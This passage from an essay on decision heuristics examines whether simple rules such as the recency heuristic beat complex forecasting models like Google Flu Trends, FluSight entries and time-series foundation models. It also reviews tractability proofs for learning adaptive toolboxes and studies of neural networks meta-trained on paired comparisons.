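One of Gigerenzer's examples shows when it makes sense to rely on recent events. Local records list one child's accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. If every accident counts equally, the river still looks safer, by 2 to 12, but any parent would now keep their child out of it. Gigerenzer presents this as a case where updating on the whole record misleads, but the mistake comes from assuming that the river hasn't changed. A Bayesian learner that allowed for the arrival of crocodiles would also avoid the river.

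Gigerenzer proposes psychological AI, which builds human heuristics into algorithms for unstable problems. He describes a rule that predicts whether defendants will fail to appear in court. Defendants get 3 points if they are under 21, 2 if they are 21 to 30 and 1 if they are 31 to 50. They get 2 more for one earlier failure to appear, or 3 more for more than one. A 25-year-old with no earlier failures scores 2, below the threshold of 3.5, and is released until trial. The rule matched machine-learning models that used all 64 available features. A statistical procedure chose the two features and estimated their weights, but only after researchers had told it to keep few features and round the weights. The proposal is again about design, since the procedure would not have produced so simple a rule without those instructions.

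### Google Flu Trends and the latest observation

The best-known test of the principle is about predicting flu. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were related to flu. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) describe how Google's engineers went through 50 million search queries, selected 45 variables and added them up with weights. The engineers fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. In the following year, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.97 with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

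Swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009. Google's flu-prediction algorithm had learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer, and its predictions were too low for months. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, but between August 2011 and September 2013 the new version overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of 108 weeks. One likely reason is that news reports led healthy people to search for flu. Google revised the algorithm twice more and closed the service in 2015.

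Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's:

$$p_t = o_{t-1}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction for week $t$ and $o_{t-1}$ is the CDC's figure for the week before, which the agency publishes on a Friday. The comparison covered every week for which Google's predictions exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. On average, the recency heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. As a share of the true value, the average errors were 9% and 20%. Predicting no flu visits at all would have given an average error of about 1.8 points.

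The CDC later revises its weekly figures. The main comparison used the final versions, which forecasters could not have had at the time. With the initial figures, the error was 0.27 points for the recency heuristic and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

The rule's accuracy also depends on which observation it repeats. Repeating the figure from the same week a year earlier gave an error of 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Google Flu Trends. Like the recency heuristic, this rule uses one data point and has nothing to estimate, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the recency heuristic's lower error.

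Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a regression that predicted each week from the week before and re-estimated its slope and intercept every week. Its predictions were almost identical to those of the recency heuristic, so it must have learned to multiply the latest value by about 1 and add almost nothing. With the initial CDC figures, it did slightly better, with an error of 0.24 points. This is a small example of a learner arriving at a human heuristic by itself, although the researchers gave it only one cue.

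Katsikopoulos and colleagues derive their rule from psychology, citing an 1838 "law of recency", according to which recent experiences come to mind most easily. But forecasters already knew the rule as the naive forecast, and economists knew it as the random walk forecast, so people can arrive at it without studying the mind.

### Why the latest value wins after a shift

The economist Jennifer Castle explains the result in one of four commentaries on the flu article. Suppose a quantity stays close to 2 for six weeks (2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0) and then jumps to about 5. One forecaster predicts the average of all earlier weeks, and another repeats the latest value.

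| Week | Actual value | Average of earlier weeks | Error | Latest value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Both forecasters fail to predict the jump. A week later, the latest value reflects whatever caused the jump, even if the forecaster doesn't know the cause. The average is still too low in week 10 because six of its nine values are out of date.

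Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, points out that repeating the latest value doubles the error variance when conditions are stable. Suppose each observation equals a fixed level plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster who knows the level has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Repeating the latest value gives $2\sigma^2$, because the noise in the last observation adds to the noise in the next. If the level then shifts by $d$ and the first forecaster doesn't notice, their error rises to $\sigma^2 + d^2$. The error from repeating the latest value returns to $2\sigma^2$ after one week. From then on, the latest value is the better prediction if $d$ is larger than $\sigma$.

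The recency heuristic's prediction depends on a single noisy observation, so it varies from sample to sample. This qualifies the explanation given by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who write that the heuristic has zero variance because it has no numbers to estimate.

Exponential smoothing is a compromise between the two forecasters. It moves the old prediction part of the way towards the latest observation. If it moves halfway, the expected squared error in quiet times is about $1.33\sigma^2$, and each week after a shift removes half of the remaining gap. Moving all the way gives the recency heuristic, which is therefore an extreme case of exponential smoothing, much as tallying is an extreme case of the half-ridge model. A learner that estimated how far to move would come close to the recency heuristic if shifts were frequent and the noise small. Gigerenzer describes a study of US flu from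 February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted its usual pattern. Exponential smoothing predicted best, and none of the more complex models consistently beat the recency heuristic.

### Objections and replies

Google Flu Trends was a weak benchmark for the recency heuristic. Its original version used only searches, while the heuristic used the CDC's latest figure, so the two differed in information as well as complexity. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues had already found that regressions on past CDC reports were more accurate. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* adds that the algorithm's errors were correlated from week to week and varied with the season, so anyone who had compared its recent predictions with the CDC's reports could have corrected some of the error.

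In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the study tested only one time series and no strong machine-learning method. They expect a single model trained on many regions to do better, since flu spreads similarly in different places. They also want forecasts to include a range, because a hospital needs to know how bad the week might get as well as the most likely number of patients.

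Castle accepts that the recency heuristic beat Google Flu Trends but thinks it won because it adapts, not because it is simple. Always predicting the same number is even simpler and usually works badly. A complex model can also adapt if its designers build it to. Castle cites research in which searches for "cough" and "high fever" helped predict flu visits, and in which unusually high levels at Thanksgiving pointed to a bad winter. The recency heuristic ignores both signals. It also fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases go from 100 to 200 to 400, it predicts 200 for the third week.

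In their reply, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, tested rules that also use the latest change:

$$p_t = o_{t-1} + a\,(o_{t-1} - o_{t-2}).$$

With $a = 0$ this is the recency heuristic. With $a = 1$ the latest change continues in full, so the prediction for the growing epidemic would be 300. The best value of $a$ on the 2004–2007 data was 0.44. On the 2007–2015 data, using the latest change reduced the average error only slightly. The reply supports testing models trained on many regions, but argues that methods of controlling overfitting probably cannot deal with a sudden shock that nobody has noticed.

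Those tests all involved predictions for the current week, and the advantage of relying on the latest value shrinks for predictions further ahead. Gigerenzer reports a 2021 study that compared this recency heuristic with a neural network, two regression models and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. None of them beat the heuristic at predicting one or two weeks ahead, but the neural network was the most accurate at three or four weeks.

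### Flu forecasting in real time

Gigerenzer intends the principle to cover newer systems too. *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book published in Behavioral Scientist, applies it to every algorithm that uses the past to predict an uncertain future. The CDC's forecasting challenge, FluSight, is a good test because teams submit their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Its baseline predicts that hospital admissions will be the same as the previous week's, with a range based on past weekly changes.

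*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, when hospital admissions were a new target and COVID-19 had disrupted earlier seasons. A year later, 12 of 18 did. The CDC also combines the teams' forecasts by taking their median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compares this combined forecast with the baseline over three seasons. The table gives the average error in national weekly admissions for the current week and the next three.

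| Season | Baseline | Combined forecast | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 4,649 | 3,931 | 15% |
| 2023–24 | 3,369 | 2,890 | 14% |
| 2024–25 | 6,698 | 4,103 | 39% |

The advantage over the baseline was largest in 2024–25, the most changeable season. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that admissions rose late that season, peaked twice and reached over 50,000 a week. A simple reading of the stable-world principle would predict the opposite. Gigerenzer could reasonably answer that fast change can still be predictable, since epidemics tend to rise and fall in familiar ways. But the principle's defenders would then need a way to tell beforehand which problems are unstable, or they could call any problem stable after a complex method outperforms a simple one.

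Frutos and colleagues also used recent performance to combine forecasts, giving each team's model a weight based on its accuracy over the last two, four or six weeks. In 2024–25, the two-week weighted average had the lowest error, 3,139 admissions. They suggest that shorter periods may suit changeable seasons and longer ones may suit stable seasons. But in 2022–23, all three weighted averages did worse than the baseline, with errors above 5,300 admissions.

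Individual AI systems have had mixed results. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a system that uses diffusion, the same kind of method as many image generators. It scored 1.10 in 2023–24 and 0.71 in 2024–25, on a scale where the baseline scores 1 and lower is better. In 2024–25 it also had the smallest average error of 36 models. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a network roughly matched the baseline when forecasting four weeks ahead in Italy's equivalent of FluSight. Google has also returned to flu forecasting, and CDC (2026) lists one of Google's models among the season's entrants.

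Search data may still be useful alongside official figures. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) adds cleaned search data to a model of hospital admissions. The admissions figures arrive a week late, while the search data are available immediately.

### Foundation models and language models

Time-series foundation models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of series, such as sales, traffic and weather, and can then predict new ones. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, TimesFM and Chronos-2, on 40 sets of epidemic data covering diseases from measles to Zika. The two had the lowest median errors among 15 methods for short, medium and long forecasts, and repeating the last value had the highest.

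The comparison is less favourable to the simple rule than the flu study was. The short forecasts ran for seven days, four weeks or six months, depending on the data, and the latest value is most useful for predicting the next observation. Nearly half of the data sets contain daily COVID-19 counts, which often fall at weekends for administrative reasons, so repeating the value from the same day last week might be a better simple rule for them. The outbreaks also ended before Chronos-2 was released, so nobody was predicting an unknown future. Panja and colleagues found that the foundation models did best on diseases with more regular patterns, such as COVID-19 and flu, while conventional machine-learning methods did better on more irregular ones, such as dengue and Zika, which tend to break out suddenly. That partly supports the stable-world principle, although the conventional methods include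 random forests, which are far more complex than repeating the last value. The foundation models' advantage was also less consistent on small data sets with many zeros, where the conventional methods sometimes did better on short forecasts.

Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared methods on about twenty years of US flu visits. They didn't include the last-value rule. Their simplest method was ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. These are some of the mean squared errors:

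| Method | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos, with no training on flu | 0.151 | 1.247 |
| TimeLLM, built on a language model | 0.394 | 1.050 |
| PatchTST, a network trained only on flu | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| MultiFoundationCore, a mix of several forecasters | 0.118 | 0.627 |

Chronos did no better than ARIMA at forecasting one week ahead. At four weeks, ARIMA was barely better than predicting the historical average, and the best network, which was the researchers' own, had less than a third of ARIMA's error. This matches the 2021 study, in which using the latest value as the forecast was hard to beat only at short range.

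TimeLLM was the least accurate of these five methods at forecasting one week ahead. When it had no training on flu, its error in a separate one-week test was 10.4, compared with 0.15 for Chronos. Jafari and colleagues suspect that turning numbers into language-like units loses detail that matters for epidemics. But TimeLLM uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. A current language model could also read news reports of an outbreak or run a forecasting program, neither of which this test allowed.

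### Do these systems rely on the latest value?

A network can adapt to change even if its weights stay fixed, because it receives new observations as inputs. The recency heuristic works the same way, applying a fixed rule to new observations. Jafari and colleagues periodically retrained PatchTST on all the data so far. Retraining every 10 weeks instead of every 200 reduced its average error by only about 4%. PatchTST could apparently still use what it had learned from old flu seasons in later ones, as long as it also received recent figures.

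We can measure how much a system relies on the latest value by raising that value by one unit and seeing how far the prediction moves. For the recency heuristic, the next week's prediction rises by one unit, and changing earlier values has no effect. For the rule with $a = 0.44$, the prediction rises by 1.44 units, while raising the second most recent value by one unit lowers the prediction by 0.44 units. The flu comparisons mainly report errors, which can be similar even when two systems use different information.

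A system that always repeated the latest value would have the same error as the baseline. The combined FluSight forecast had 39% less error in 2024–25, so it must often have predicted something else. For forecasts several weeks ahead, rewarding an AI system for accuracy therefore steers it away from the recency heuristic. For forecasts one week ahead, a system could make nearly the same predictions as someone who repeats last week's figure, as the two-number regression did, but it might still use many earlier values to make them.

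## Can a learner find the rule that fits?

A rule can be easy to apply but hard to find. Someone using take-the-best to compare two cities may look up only one or two facts, but they need to know which facts to check, in what order, and when another rule would work better. The argument that AI systems would arrive at human heuristics depends on the assumption that a learner rewarded for accuracy can work this out. The claim that evolution gave people suitable heuristics depends on a similar assumption.

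### The tractability objection

Gigerenzer's group calls a person's collection of heuristics the adaptive toolbox. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that finding a good toolbox is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a reasonable time for every environment. They extend earlier work by Maria Otworowska, Iris van Rooij and others at Radboud University.

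In their model, an environment is a list of situations. Some events occur in a situation and others don't, and some actions are satisfactory and others aren't. A heuristic is a list of cues, each paired with an action (such as "if the stranger smiles, trust them"), with a default action at the end. The decider goes down the list and performs the action attached to the first cue that holds. A toolbox consists of several heuristics and a selector, which is another list of cues that determines which heuristic to use. This format covers most of the heuristics that Gigerenzer's group has proposed, though not tallying. The toolbox's ecological rationality is

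$$er = \frac{\text{number of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action}}{\text{number of situations}}.$$

The learner has to find a toolbox that reaches a minimum value of $er$ within set limits on the number and length of its heuristics.

With only ten events and ten actions, there are about $4 \times 10^{45}$ possible toolboxes. That alone doesn't make the problem hard. Ten playing cards have 3.6 million possible orders, yet anyone can sort them with at most 45 comparisons. So Rich and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), and the objection depends on that conjecture being true.

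"Efficient" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$. A search whose time doubles with each added cue is not efficient. At a billion steps per second, $2^{60}$ steps take 37 years and $2^{100}$ about 40 trillion. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cues in the same time, so the objection applies to AI systems as well as to brains.

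The proof shows that anyone who could find good toolboxes efficiently could also solve a problem already known to be hard. Suppose a region has to place $k$ ambulance stations so that every town either has one or is next to a town that does. In simplified form, the proof turns this into a toolbox problem as follows:

1. Treat each town as a situation, and let cue $i$ hold in situation $j$ if a station in town $i$ would serve town $j$.
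2. Make the same action satisfactory in all these situations.
3. Add a situation in which no cue holds and only a different action is satisfactory. That action then has to be the default.

A single heuristic with $k$ cues now works in every situation only if stations in the $k$ corresponding towns would serve the whole region.

Rich and colleagues show that the problem remains hard under several conditions that might seem to make it easy:

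- The learner knows that a good toolbox exists.
- The learner already has a good toolbox, and the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time.
- There are only two actions, or the toolbox has only one heuristic.
- The minimum value of $er$ is low, as long as it is above zero.

The result for low standards is weaker than it sounds. If there are $N$ actions and every situation has at least one satisfactory action, then always performing the action that is satisfactory in the most situations succeeds in at least $1/N$ of them. In paired comparisons, a decider can get half the pairs right without using any cues. Finding a poor toolbox can therefore be hard only if there are many actions or some situations have no satisfactory action.

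The result for slow change matters more for evolution and learning, which often proceed by small improvements. It implies that a minor change in the environment can require a very different toolbox. A learner that accepts only small improvements may get stuck with a bad toolbox even though a good one exists.

Luck is not a good explanation for people finding rules that fit, though it is a possible one. Rich and colleagues compare it to explaining 100 tails in a row as the result of a fair coin. People would also have had to get lucky again every time their environment changed.

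A more promising reply is that the proofs concern the worst case. *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017) compares the toolbox problem to the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through many cities, which is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies still plan good routes. *A Theory of Universal Learning* points out that real data are rarely worst-case and that machines often learn much faster than worst-case theory predicts, though it studies how quickly errors fall as data accumulate, not computing time. Rich and colleagues accept that the difficulty may come from unusual environments, and want researchers to identify the conditions that rule these out. They don't claim that people lack adaptive toolboxes, and they note that Bayesian theories of the mind also face intractability.

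### When the problem becomes tractable

The problem becomes tractable when there are few cues and either few actions overall or few satisfactory actions in each situation. Cues that always match each other count as one. Limiting the size of the toolbox or accepting a lower standard is not enough, as Sweers (2015) showed in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*.

It is unclear whether everyday environments meet these conditions. Sweers notes that the front page of a newspaper contains more than a hundred yes-or-no facts. Many real cues overlap, but the proof requires them to match perfectly. The condition that few actions are satisfactory is more plausible. For example, a hungry person on a hot day may find only a few foods satisfactory, such as a salad or an ice cream.

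Even where the conditions hold, a "tractable" problem may still be slow to solve. Sweers's proof uses a method that lists and tests every possible toolbox, which no computer could do for ten cues and 50 actions. The proof guarantees only that the time won't grow exponentially as other parts of the problem grow.

The German city problem has only two possible answers and nine cues, so a computer can solve it by testing all 186 million combinations of cue order and direction. The tractability objection therefore applies much more strongly to learning a whole toolbox for life than to learning one rule for one task.

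### Simulated evolution

In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues (2015) simulated the evolution of toolboxes. They generated each environment from a random toolbox with five heuristics, so at least one toolbox could act perfectly in it. They put the number of possible toolboxes at about $10^{72}$, even with only ten cues and 50 decisions.

Each population started with 500 simple, random toolboxes. Toolboxes that made more correct decisions were more likely to survive and reproduce, and random changes produced new variants. In the baseline condition, every parent had at least one child and a 33% chance of a second. A second condition raised the death rate slightly to strengthen selection, and a third instead raised the chance of a second child to 47%. The researchers ran 20 simulations of each condition. They counted a toolbox as ecologically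 rational only if it was right in at least half of all situations.

| Condition | Populations that survived | Average share of correct decisions in surviving populations | Average share in populations that died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | – | 2.8% |
| Higher death rate | 20% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| More offspring | 80% | 4.4% | 2.7% |

Choosing at random among 50 actions would be right 2% of the time, so the average toolbox was barely better than chance. The best toolboxes were right about 20% of the time. Populations could survive without becoming ecologically rational. Having more children helped them survive but did not make them much more accurate.

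These simulations are weak evidence about evolution in general because selection in them was so mild. In the baseline condition, a toolbox that was never right still had a 65% chance of surviving and reproducing, compared with 81% for one that was right half the time. In an environment built this way, one action is typically correct in about a quarter of situations, so a toolbox that always performed it would have done far better than the average in any condition. The simulated populations failed to keep even this simple solution, so their results give little basis for judging whether a better evolutionary process could find a good toolbox. *The Plausibility of Evolving an Adaptive Toolbox* (2015), a student thesis, reports further simulations with populations of fixed and varying size, and does not find the toolbox plausibly evolvable in either.

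Otworowska and colleagues also calculated how long a purely random search would take to find one good toolbox, using a smaller design with three heuristics. In a population of 500 with 15-year generations, a toolbox that is right half the time would take about 16 million years to appear, and one that is right 60% of the time would take about 125 billion. But natural selection can keep a partly successful toolbox and build on it, so we can't infer from these figures how long evolution would need.

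### Finding a good cue order

Take-the-best raises a smaller version of the same problem, because someone has to order its cues. Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that finding the order with the fewest errors on a set of pairs is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but proposed solutions are easy to check. Assuming again that P ≠ NP, no efficient method can even guarantee an order that keeps errors within a fixed multiple of the minimum. The obstacle is computation rather than data, since the number of examples a learner needs grows only in proportion to the number of cues.

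Ranking cues by validity is easy but can miss a perfect cue order, one that gets every pair right. Suppose four cities, from largest to smallest, have the cue profiles 111, 110, 101 and 010. Checking the cues from left to right gets all six pairs right. But the validities of the three cues are 1, .67 and .75, so take-the-best checks the third cue before the second and wrongly puts 101 ahead of 110. The greedy method, which recalculates validities after each cue using only the undecided pairs, finds the perfect order here. Schmitt and Martignon proved that it always finds a perfect order when one exists.

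In practice, the differences between orders are often small. Şimşek and Buckmann cite a comparison by Martignon and Hoffrage on the German cities, which measured how well different orders fit the pairs used to choose them:

| Cue order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.758 |
| Greedy | 0.756 |
| By validity | 0.742 |
| Random | 0.700 |

Ranking by validity achieves almost three-quarters of the possible improvement over a random order, and the greedy method achieves 97% of it. The best order gets only about seven more of the 3,403 pairs right than the greedy order does.

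Şimşek and Buckmann found a similar pattern in their 63 data sets. The greedy order fit as well as the best order, or nearly as well, in every data set, though they had to approximate the best order for data sets with seven or more cues. Ranking cues by validity came very close in all but a few data sets, partly because take-the-best rarely goes beyond the first cue when that cue is numerical. When they converted the cues to yes-or-no form, ranking by validity did somewhat worse but was still close to the best order in most data sets.

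On new pairs, however, ranking by validity did better than the greedy method at some training sizes, and worse at none, in 35 of the 63 data sets. The reverse was true in only four. A learner that can't find the best order for its training data may therefore lose no accuracy on new pairs.

Critics had also complained that working out how valid each cue is for the German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, one for each of nine cues in each of 3,403 pairs of cities, which is a lot for a person but trivial for a computer. Şimşek and Buckmann reply that people can learn a useful rule from a few independent pairs.

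### Knowing which cues matter

These comparisons start with cues that somebody has already chosen. Wallin and Gärdenfors (2000), in *Smart people that make simple heuristics work*, argue that the core of ecological rationality is choosing the right heuristic and the relevant cues, more than the heuristics themselves. Researchers had taken most of their examples from sources such as statistics textbooks, where the cues were already selected.

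The German city figures support this. Guessing gets half the pairs right, checking the nine cues in random order gets 70%, and checking them in the best order gets 75.8%. So 20 of the 25.8 percentage points gained over guessing come from having useful cues and knowing their directions. A learner that had to choose nine cues from a thousand facts about each city would face about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ possible sets, not counting the different orders.

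Wallin and Gärdenfors suggest that people narrow the choice by reasoning about causes. For example, someone might reason that only a large city has enough supporters to pay for a top football team, and so find a useful cue without counting any pairs of cities. People are also good at noticing which things vary together, although Wallin and Gärdenfors admit that nobody knows how people do this.

In *Simon's scissors*, Marewski, Katsikopoulos and Guercini (2024), who favour heuristics, propose "meta-heuristics", or rules for discovering heuristics. The hardness proofs apply to these as well, so a quick meta-heuristic can't succeed in every environment, but it might work in those that people usually face.

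### What large-scale training changes

Training a neural network means searching for a rule before the system has to make decisions. This can take months of computing time, but the trained system then makes each decision quickly. Meta-learning spreads the computation over many related tasks. Otworowska and colleagues suggest that human learning might find good toolboxes in a similar way, by building a model of the environment and using it to guide the search. But they point out that such learning would not be frugal, even if the heuristics it produced were.

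More computing power doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty, but a network can avoid much of it by learning a different kind of rule. The proofs apply to finding a short list of cues or a small set of such lists. A large network can instead be accurate by combining many cues in complicated ways.

The usual training method may also favour weighted sums over cue orders. It changes the network's weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the error slightly. In a weighted sum, a small change in a weight slightly changes the predictions, so the method can work out which changes reduce the error. Swapping two cues in take-the-best reverses some choices and leaves the others unchanged, so there is no small step from one order to the other. A network could therefore end up with a weighted sum even where a cue order would make the same choices.

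When several rules are almost equally accurate, as the greedy and best orders are for the German cities, two networks starting from different random weights could also learn different rules.

People have written down many of the cues they use, which gives language models help that evolution didn't have. A model could learn from text that cities with top football teams tend to be large, and so avoid most of the search for cues. It might then use the same cues as people because it learned them from people, even if it would never have found them by studying cities.

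## Neural networks trained on human-like decisions

One way to test whether a learner would arrive at human heuristics is to train a neural network on many paired comparisons and examine the rule it learns. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, then tested whether people use the same rules. They trained some networks only to be accurate and penalised others for complexity as well. Comparing the two kinds helps show whether a heuristic appears because it suits the environment or because it saves resources.

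### Learning to weigh cues

Each task consisted of ten pairs of options with four numerical cues. For each pair, the network predicted which option would win and then received the correct answer. The true cue weights stayed the same within a task but differed between tasks. Binz and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution centred on zero, so a cue could count for or against an option. They also allowed the cues to be correlated, and added enough noise that a near-ideal learner would get 85% of its choices right by the tenth pair.

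The network estimates the four weights from the pairs it has seen and compares the options by their weighted sums. Both kinds of heuristic are special cases of a weighted sum. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give tallying, which for numerical cues means adding up the values, and weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give a one-reason rule that uses only the top cue.

The network is recurrent, which means that it carries a summary of earlier trials forward in its internal activity. Training took a million steps of 32 tasks each and adjusted about 52,000 internal parameters. After that the parameters stayed fixed, and the network adapted to a new task only through changes in its activity. This is a form of meta-learning, and Binz and colleagues call their version bounded meta-learned inference. Training minimises

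$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{10} -\log p(c_t \mid x_t, h_t, \Theta)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is the correct answer on trial t, $x_t$ the cue differences, $h_t$ the earlier trials and $\Theta$ the network's parameters. The first part grows when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The second part is the network's description length, the amount of information needed to store its parameters. It measures how far the learned distribution of parameter values, $q$, departs from a prior, $p$, that favours values near zero. A parameter takes fewer digits to store if the network works just as well when its value is slightly wrong.

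The number β sets how heavily complexity is penalized. With β = 0, the network is trained only for accuracy and comes close to Bayesian inference with the right prior. The penalty applies to storing the network that works out the weights, not to looking up a cue or adding it to the total.

Binz and colleagues also answer the objection that optimising under constraints takes too much calculation. They argue that the computationally intensive search happens during meta-learning, which for people could mean evolution or years of experience, and that applying the result to a new task is quick.

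### Reading a strategy from the weights

To see which strategy a network used, Binz and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of its weights. Economists use this number to measure how unequally a country's people share its income. For $d$ cues it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \big||w_i| - |w_j|\big|}{2d\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|}.$$

Equal weights give 0. If one cue has all the weight, the coefficient is $1 - 1/d$, which is 0.75 for four cues and 0.5 for two. Here are some examples with four cues:

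| Weights | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 8, 7 | 0.07 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.18 |
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.38 |
| 27, 9, 3, 1 | 0.53 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

When cues are numerical, the lower cues can outweigh the top one even with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so only a coefficient close to 0.75 indicates a one-reason rule.

### Three environments

Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments. In the first, the cues always came in order of importance but their directions varied. In the second, higher values always counted in an option's favour but the order varied. In the third, both varied.

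| What the network could rely on | Networks with a cost (β = 0.01) | Networks without a cost (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue ranking | Close to 0.75, a one-reason rule | Wide range, leaning towards one cue in early trials |
| Cue directions | Close to 0, tallying | Leaning towards tallying in early trials, less equal later |
| Neither | Full range, weighted sums | Full range, weighted sums |

The same objective therefore produced both kinds of heuristic, whereas the Bayesian models of Parpart and colleagues had needed an extra decision rule to get from tallying to take-the-best.

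The networks in the right-hand column matter most for the argument about AI. They had adapted to the same environments as the others, but without the penalty they used heuristics only as a starting point. Binz and colleagues conclude that "being adapted to the environment alone is not a sufficient justification for heuristics".

The way they generated the tasks explains the early leaning. Suppose we draw four weights from a standard normal distribution and rank them by size, ignoring their signs. On average they come out like this:

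| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Average square | 2.47 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

When the ranking is fixed but the directions are unknown, all four estimates start at zero. The first correct answer then moves each estimate roughly in proportion to the average square of its weight. If the options differ equally on every cue, the top cue then has about 62% of the total weight, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.48. With more evidence, the estimates approach the true weights, whose Gini coefficient averages about 0.32.

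When the directions are fixed instead, each weight averages 0.80 before the first answer, the value that also appeared in the half-ridge model. The network therefore starts with equal weights, which become less equal as it learns.

The penalty keeps the network using the strategy it starts with. When the cue directions are known, tallying requires no learning, so a network can do it with very few parameters. When the cue ranking is known, the network only has to learn the direction of one cue. In the third environment, no cue stands out in advance and adding up cues with unknown directions is no better than guessing, so neither shortcut is useful.

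In this case, the first premise of the five-premise argument fails more than the fourth. The networks without a cost found the rule that fits, but that rule was a weighted sum because the lower cues still carried useful information. If only one cue had mattered in every task, they would presumably have learned to use only that cue. They were also trained on millions of tasks and then tested on the same kinds, so the result doesn't show how they would perform if the environment changed.

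Binz and colleagues concede that their tasks may not resemble real decisions. They also built the weighted sum into the network's last step. The network could set three weights to zero, but it received all four cues on every trial and could not stop its search early. It could therefore match a person's choices and use the same information without following the same steps.

### The experiments with people

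To test the predictions on people, Binz and colleagues showed students at the University of Marburg several numbers about each of two aliens and asked them to predict which would win a sports competition. The invented setting prevented participants from using what they already knew. Each person did 30 tasks of ten pairs, with feedback after every choice.

| What participants knew | Cues | Participants | Correct choices | What described them best |
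|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue ranking | 4 | 28 | 68% | Top cue alone for 23 |
| Cue directions | 4 | 24 | 74% | Tallying for all 24 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | The network model for 22 |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57% | Unclear: the network model for 9, tallying for 6 |

The first two results are striking because all the information was free and immediately available. Most earlier evidence for one-reason rules came from experiments in which people had to pay for cues, wait for them or recall them from memory.

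The first result, 23 out of 28, is less clear-cut than it seems because the comparison left out the network model. When Binz and colleagues included it, it described 12 of the 28 participants better than the top cue alone did, and at least seven of those 12 must have been among the 23. The 12 also had lower fitted values of β, which correspond to more complex strategies, so some people classed as relying on one cue may have given the other cues a little weight.

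The near-ideal learner in the comparison was also weaker than it could have been, because Binz and colleagues gave it the same prior in every experiment, which made no use of the ranking or the directions. Participants saw the cues in order and knew what the order meant, so the display may have encouraged them to read only the top number.

The evidence for tallying is stronger, because it was decisively the best description of every participant in the second experiment. The network model then described 20 of the 24 participants even better, but only because of the first trial in each task. The tallying rule in the comparison had to learn from feedback whether higher totals win, so its first choice was a guess. Participants already knew that higher values help. A tallying rule with the same knowledge might have described them as well as the network did.

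Participants did better with directions than with a ranking. Binz and colleagues suggest this is because people are more used to positive relationships, but the ranking task may also have been harder. With weights of the average sizes above, cues unrelated to each other and no noise, tallying with known directions gets 84% of pairs right, while using only the top cue gets 80%. Participants in the ranking experiment also had to discover that cue's direction first.

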